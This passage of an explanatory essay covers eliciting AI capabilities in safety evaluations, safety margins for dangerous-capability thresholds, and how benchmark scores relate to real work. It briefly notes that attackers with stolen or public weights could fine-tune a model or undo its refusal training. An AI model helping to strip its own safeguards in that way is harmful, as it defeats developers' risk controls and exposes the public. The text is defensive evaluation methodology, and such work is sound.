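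In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was revising it.

In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic also asked testers to allow for the resources of a realistic attacker, such as a harness, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to assume that attackers could get around safety training or steal the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with the elicitation that Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies reported. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and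 nuclear knowledge.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a common feature of company policies, meaning that companies intend to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate them. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and mentions careful prompts and external tools as ways to reach that limit. Neither document ties its goal to a particular attacker.

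Testers who try to match a named attacker know roughly when they have done enough, but they may misjudge the attacker's resources. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state. Testers who aim for the model's upper limit avoid this guess, but have no stopping point. The Code's combination of misusers and expected use seems the most sensible of these targets because it covers both attacks and accidents, but each company must decide who the relevant misusers are.

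### How large the gap is

A test can badly understate what a model can do. In 2024, Google's Project Zero security team retested language models on a public set of security exercises and gave them ordinary analysis tools, such as a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of exercises and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. The team also let the models reason at length and make many attempts, so the tools don't explain the whole gain.

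In the other case, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whom Starace cites, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If 50% had been a danger threshold, the two scores would have led to opposite decisions about the model.

Measurements since then differ too much to show a clear trend. Switching between well-made harnesses now barely changes strong models' scores in most software repair tests, but it can change them greatly on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own harness and under an hour in OpenAI's Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. A tester who used only Codex, assuming that the developer's own product would get the best results, could have reported less than half the time horizon that METR measured in its own harness.

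Gaps in percentage points also shrink automatically as scores approach 100%, so it helps to look at the share of failures that better elicitation removes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it lowered a failure rate of 67% by 29.2 points, a 44% reduction. In the software tests by Dan and colleagues, Inkling scored only 7.5 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, but it had 47% fewer failures. Inkling is one model with unusually large harness effects, and some of the difference may be chance. Still, a small gap in points doesn't necessarily mean that elicitation has stopped mattering.

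Gringras (2026) found that harnesses had little effect on the safety-benchmark scores of six leading models when the question format stayed the same. Many such benchmarks record how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses a request, so they are a poor measure of how much a determined user could get the model to do.

The gap has probably narrowed on familiar software tasks, where developers have trained their models heavily and scores are close to the maximum. There is no good evidence that it is narrowing on unfamiliar tasks, and Starace concludes that it won't necessarily shrink as models improve. Tests for dangerous abilities are often closer to unfamiliar tasks, because they are secret and few people have tuned a harness for them. These figures cover only methods that somebody has already tried, so the true gap could be larger.

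### A worked safety margin

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a company to include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The following invented example shows one simple way to set the margin.

A company has 200 tasks in a sealed environment that stand in for a dangerous ability. Before testing, it decides that a success rate of 50% would require extra safeguards. It also knows from earlier models that users later found methods that solved up to a quarter of the tasks its own best tests had failed. Let u be the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the measured score, and r the share of the remaining failures that better elicitation might remove:

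upper estimate = u + r × (1 − u)

| | Tool-free test | Tool-enabled test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 24 of 200 (12%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| Upper end of 95% interval (u) | 17% | 45% |
| Upper estimate with r = 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Decision at a threshold of 50% | Below the threshold | Cannot rule out the ability |

With tools, the model scored 12 points below the threshold, which doesn't show that it is dangerous but is too close for the company to safely assume that it isn't. The company can add the safeguards or spend more time on elicitation to find out whether r should be smaller. With the same margin and number of tasks, the model would have to score roughly 27% or less to pass.

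The company would have cleared the model on the tool-free test because it used the wrong margin for that test. The 25% estimate came from well-elicited tests, but in this example tools alone cut failures by 30%, from 176 to 124. A company that relies on a tool-free test needs a separate estimate of what tools would add, and the only dependable way to get one is to run the test with tools.

Combining the upper end of the interval with the highest estimate of r is cautious, because they are unlikely to both be that high. A company could reasonably use a smaller margin, provided it chooses the method before it sees the score.

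When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a margin that also covered future models. It started with the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected the fast end of the trend in OpenAI's models to April 2026, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It judged that agents at that level would still be unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people.

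This upper limit was about seven times the measured time horizon, but it was valid only for the period the forecast covered. By June 2026, the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol reached 40 hours even under METR's usual rule for cheating, so the measurement alone could not rule out a time horizon of 20 hours. A margin should therefore have an expiry date, and a new model, tool or elicitation method may require a test before that date.

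OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This shows how the burden of proof can work in practice. If a rule requires action whenever a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, nobody has to demonstrate the full ability first.

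### Objections to extensive elicitation

Elicitation has no natural end, because someone can always try another prompt or harness. Testers can set a budget that matches the relevant users and plot the score against the effort spent. If the score stops rising well before the budget runs out, as it did in METR's token curve, more of the same effort is unlikely to help. However, the curve only covers the methods tested, and a new tool could raise the score again. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, testers should report the result as inconclusive.

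Too much caution can also waste money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced as Astra approached the critical cyber threshold, adds a computing overhead of about 20%. That could be worth paying for if a model has a serious chance of crossing the threshold, but a company would waste a lot of money if it monitored every model with uncertain test results this way. More elicitation can save money if it narrows the uncertainty.

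A second objection is that testers have advantages that real misusers lack, which may include expert staff, fine-tuning and a version of the model that never refuses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that these advantages help testers stay ahead of attackers, but points out that this holds only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too. Testers should therefore measure the fully elicited model first, then test separately how much its safeguards reduce the risk. The Code requires companies to report this comparison.

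Benchmark tasks can also be easier than the real activity. METR has found that agents usually do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, so it treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper limits. This is compatible with the Singapore Consensus, which describes a different error. Weak elicitation lowers the score, while tidy tasks make a given score look more alarming than it should. Testers have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so they should estimate each one separately.

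The score may also reflect the tester's skill. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its time horizon paper and much less on the others, so models in the same study had unequal help. Testers can reveal part of this effect by running an older, freely available model in the same harness. If the older model also succeeds, the new one adds little to the danger. Testers can make a similar comparison with a control group of people who work without the model. OpenAI's threshold for high biological and chemical risk already requires a comparison of this kind, since it concerns how much the model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021.

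A success that depends on an expert's harness still matters, because once the expert publishes the harness, many less skilled people can use it. The tester should report how much expert work went into the harness and whether an ordinary user could now get something similar.

### What a tool-free test still contributes

A tool-free test shows which knowledge the model itself holds. If a model with a search engine answers a question about a dangerous subject, it may only have found a page that the user could have found without the model. If it answers correctly without tools, blocking web access won't stop it from giving users that answer. The developer would have to filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or restrict who can use it. If the weights are public, anyone who downloads them has the knowledge and may be able to undo the refusal training.

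Testing the same tasks in both conditions helps a developer choose safeguards.

| Tool-free result | Tool-enabled result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | No ability found; the decision depends on the quality of the elicitation and the margin |
| Fails | Succeeds | The ability depends on tools; limiting them may help on the developer's own service, but not if the weights are public |
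| Succeeds | Fails | The model has the ability; the harness may be faulty or may have triggered refusals |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Removing the tools won't remove the ability |

In the third case, the developer should act on the success. A harness can make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right, as the question-and-answer tests showed, and someone misusing the model could run it without the harness.

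Tool-free tests are also easy to repeat during training. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the same part of the Code, allows lighter automated tests at set points in development and exempts them from the elicitation rules. A tool-free question set suits this purpose if a fairly low score triggers a full evaluation. In the invented example, a 10% trigger would have led to the tool-enabled test, but a 50% trigger would have let development continue without it.

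## What the scores predict about work outside the test

Safety testers look for the most a model could do. Employers and forecasters usually want to know how well it will do ordinary work. They may expect a tool-enabled score to predict this better than a tool-free one, because people at work use agents with tools.

A direct study would take a dozen or more models, score each with and without tools, measure how well each does in real jobs, and check which score correlates better with job performance. None of the studies described below did this, and it would be hard to do well. Newer models tend to score higher in both conditions, and companies have also become better at using AI, so both scores would correlate with almost anything that has grown since 2024. A researcher would need models whose two scores disagree, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second of four on Humanity's Last Exam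 without tools and last with them. The study would also need similar workers to use each model over the same period.

The indirect evidence mostly comes from tests that allow tools. It can show how far success in those tests falls short of finished work, but it rarely shows how well a tool-free score would have predicted the same results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital office work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job.

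### What tools add to a test's realism

At least five things separate a tool-enabled test from real work, and allowing tools mainly helps with the first.

| Difference from real work | Effect of allowing tools in the test |
|---|---|
| The tools actually available | Narrows the gap if the test's tools resemble those at work |
| Unclear goals | Narrows it slightly, because the agent can look up missing information, but most tests still specify what to produce |
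| Human help | None, unless the test also includes people |
| Automatic scoring | None on the marking rule; can widen the gap, because files and programs are harder to mark than short answers |
| The cost of errors | Very little, because a mistake in a sandbox harms nobody, though the tester can record harmful actions |

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) show how much realism suitable tools can add to a test. They worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to design 100 tasks, each of which took bankers five hours on average. The agent gets a market-data service, a database of company filings and software for spreadsheets and slides. Agents called the language model up to 539 times on a task, and 97% of their steps involved a tool or code. Without tools, a language model could describe a financial model but couldn't deliver the workbook.

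The best of the nine models, GPT-5.4, met just over half of the marking criteria, yet bankers rated none of its outputs as ready to send to a client. A test of financial knowledge would not have shown this failure. The benchmark's tasks are still more fully specified than the real job, because the prompts spell out conventions that a banker with some experience would already know.

A tool-enabled score is probably the better predictor for jobs that consist largely of using tools, because it covers more of the job. This reasoning doesn't apply to work such as translation, which models often do without tools.

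### Code that passes tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified grades a repair automatically. According to Epoch AI, it uses tests that failed because of the fault and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models had attempted 95 tasks. 56% of the attempts passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%.

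Some of this difference comes from reviewers being strict or inconsistent. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved 68% of them. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by 68% raises it to just over 30%, which leaves a gap of about 24 percentage points. This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large.

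The gap is too wide for these problems to explain all of it. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but rejected others for failing to fix the fault or for breaking other code. For these models, maintainers would have accepted far fewer than 60% of the repairs from an agent that scored 60%.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each agent had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while a human developer would usually revise the code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could differ for current models. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at release.

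### Open-ended research and freelance projects

Open-ended research has a less clear goal than software repair. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in a model's input data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in the OpenClaw harness, with a virtual machine, open web access, rented graphics processors and $3,000 for model calls. The researchers who wrote the original paper on each question then reviewed the agent's paper.

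The agents did all the engineering, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They had outside help only on matters such as a fault in OpenClaw, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with reasonable ideas but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of trying a new approach.

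Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own automated reviews raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. In earlier work by the same group, OpenClaw with the older Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app. The contrast suggests that tools help much more when the goal is clear than when the agent has to judge what counts as a good answer.

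Paid freelance work falls between these cases because it has a written brief but no automatic test of quality. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Each took professionals 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the benchmark.

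By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5's result covers 218 of the projects, and would be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. This is a large improvement in about eight months, but the model may not account for all of it, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* states that the newer models also had stronger harnesses.

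Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* could overstate how useful agents are for real freelance work, because it leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, and these are probably harder for an agent. It could also understate their usefulness, because it gives no credit for a draft that a freelancer could finish in an hour, although such a draft might save days of work.

### From more code to more software

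Field studies follow people who use AI products in their jobs, so they include human help, unclear goals and real consequences. Good benchmark results don't guarantee a benefit in this setting. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI, although leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

Later evidence is more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that increase may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the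 same month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46% by April 2026.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. But they treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

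As the amount of code grew, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the researchers couldn't measure later defects or the value of the new code.

The same study shows why linking benchmark scores to outcomes is difficult. Three major Claude models came out during the study period, two of them widely seen as large advances in coding. When the researchers tried to estimate the effect of each release, they found an equally large effect for an invented release date in August 2025. The company's use of AI was growing so quickly that they couldn't tell what the better models had contributed.

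*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

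| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks in the human work that follows, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that a large increase in one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that finished software depends equally on code, c, and human work, h, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity:

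output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A much higher score on a benchmark that measures only code writing may therefore correspond to a small increase in finished software.

A count of releases could understate the benefit, because a developer may put more features into each release. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally grown, and found no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. It may take longer for people to start using these apps. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

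### Scores that are too low

Most of the evidence so far concerns scores that would make a reader too optimistic. Tool-free tests and minimal harnesses can cause the opposite error by making a model seem unable to do things it can do in a product.

OpenAI points to people who had GPT-5.6 Sol finish Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and win a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2 using Codex, even though its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it can hardly learn a new game. The Slay the Spire 2 win is more persuasive, because that game came out after the model's training data ended. Commercial games are still an imperfect comparison, since the web is full of guides to Pokémon and to the first Slay the Spire. But OpenAI's test with different memory settings showed that the harness was also part of the reason for the low ARC-AGI-3 score.

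OpenAI also reports that it previously traced surprisingly low scores on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. It gives no details, and it has an interest in blaming the harness, but others have had similar problems. In an early pilot, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, couldn't use OpenClaw effectively, so they switched to Opus 4.8. If they had published the first result as a measure of the model's research ability, readers could have blamed the model for a poor match with the harness.

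Even a model that suits the harness can do badly if the tester limits its reasoning. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors. With a high reasoning setting, the literature reviews and writing improved, but the final papers still weren't good enough.

Some agents also stop too soon. Kirgis and colleagues mention a leaderboard note for PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small models. According to the note, the testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. A user would probably also tell it to continue, but a harness that accepts the first stop would record a lower score.

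The lack of human help can have a larger effect than any of these settings. METR's maintainers judged first drafts, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults they found. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests had a label for AI-written code by April 2026. Developers there could give an agent the right files, correct it and ask again. A model that answers programming questions once, without running any code, gets none of this help, so its score could greatly understate how much work developers can give it.

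Experts can also be too pessimistic. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except the fault in OpenClaw.

Underestimating a model can do as much harm as overestimating it, but people are less likely to notice the mistake. A company soon sees the bad work if it buys a poor product, but it never sees the work that a good product it rejected would have done.

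The best check on a low score is to run the test again with the settings and tools of a real product. If the score rises sharply, the original conditions were limiting the model, but if the same failures recur, the model is more likely to be the cause. Kirgis and colleagues did this by giving one of their research questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in its native harness, Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days, whereas Opus 4.8 had left more than half unspent. But like Opus, it ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. This single rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw, the original harness, caused the failures. A better harness might still have prevented them, especially as the team had spent less time tuning Codex.

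### How to read a developer's results table

Developers usually announce a model with a table of its scores beside those of older models and competitors' models. A reader should find four things before comparing two of these scores, and they are often in the footnotes.

1. **The condition.** Look for the tools, the reasoning setting, and the limits on time and tokens. "With tools" is not enough, since it could mean a calculator or the whole web.
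2. **The harness.** Check whether every model ran in the same one. If the developer copied competitors' scores from their own announcements, the harnesses probably differ.
3. **The scoring rule.** Find out whether the score counts only finished tasks or gives partial credit, and whether it comes from one attempt, an average or the best of several.
4. **Who ran the test.** A developer knows how to get the best from its own model, but it also chooses which results to publish. An outside tester has less reason to favour the model, but may use it badly.

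Scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer, depend on the scoring rule. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% includes partial credit, while the 20.6% that the benchmark's own paper reports for an earlier system counts only tasks completed in full. The two scores therefore don't show that Astra is three and a half times as good as the earlier system.

If each task is worth between 0 and 1 point and a completed task earns the full point, an average of 72.6% means the agent completed at most 72.6% of the tasks, but the true share could be much lower. Suppose every task has five equal steps, and an agent has a 72.6% chance of completing each step, regardless of the others. Its average partial credit would be 72.6%, but it would complete only 0.726⁵ = 20.2% of the tasks. Real tasks are less uniform than this, but the example shows that the two published scores could come from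 equally good agents.

Astra may well be much better than the system in the paper, but the reader can't tell from these two numbers. That would take a score for both systems under the same rule, from the original results page and paper, because copied figures often lose their labels. The other three checks still apply. A tool-free condition makes no sense here because the agent has to control the computer, but a command line could let it skip much of the clicking. The number of steps allowed, the harness and the tester could also differ between the two results.

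Partial credit can show progress on hard tasks that no agent yet finishes, and it suits work that a person will complete. Scoring only full completion is better for work that nobody will check. Even then, a pass is reliable only if the benchmark's marking is sound, as METR's maintainers showed.

### Choosing a model for a stated job

An accounting firm might want an agent to draft monthly reports for its clients from spreadsheets and bank records. The firm can learn something about a model's knowledge of accounting from tool-free scores, but it should give more weight to tests in which agents read files, run calculations and produce documents. It should look for results from the product it can buy, and prefer the share of outputs that professionals would send to a client to the share of criteria met. Independent results are the most useful for choosing two or three products to try.

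The firm can then run each product on 40 past reports, with the usual files and one round of comments from staff. It should mix in some reports that its own accountants wrote, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers accept only 70% of the human reports, an agent with a 60% acceptance rate is only 10 percentage points behind the accountants.

The acceptance rate alone still doesn't determine which product to buy. Let p be the share of drafts that are usable, h the hours a usable draft saves, c the hours needed to check any draft, e the share of drafts with a serious mistake that the check misses, and L the hours each such mistake costs:

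hours saved per report = p × h − c − e × L

In this example, a usable draft saves 3 hours, a check takes half an hour, and a missed mistake costs 60 hours.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts (p) | 60% | 50% |
| Serious mistakes missed (e) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Hours saved before the cost of mistakes | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Hours lost to mistakes | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Net hours saved per report | 0.70 | 0.88 |

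Product A produces more usable drafts, but Product B saves more time because it makes fewer serious mistakes. Most benchmarks would rank A first because they count harmless and disastrous failures equally. A trial of 40 reports is also too small to decide between them. Even if it revealed no serious mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, so the firm should start with the reports where a mistake would do the least harm and record every error it finds.
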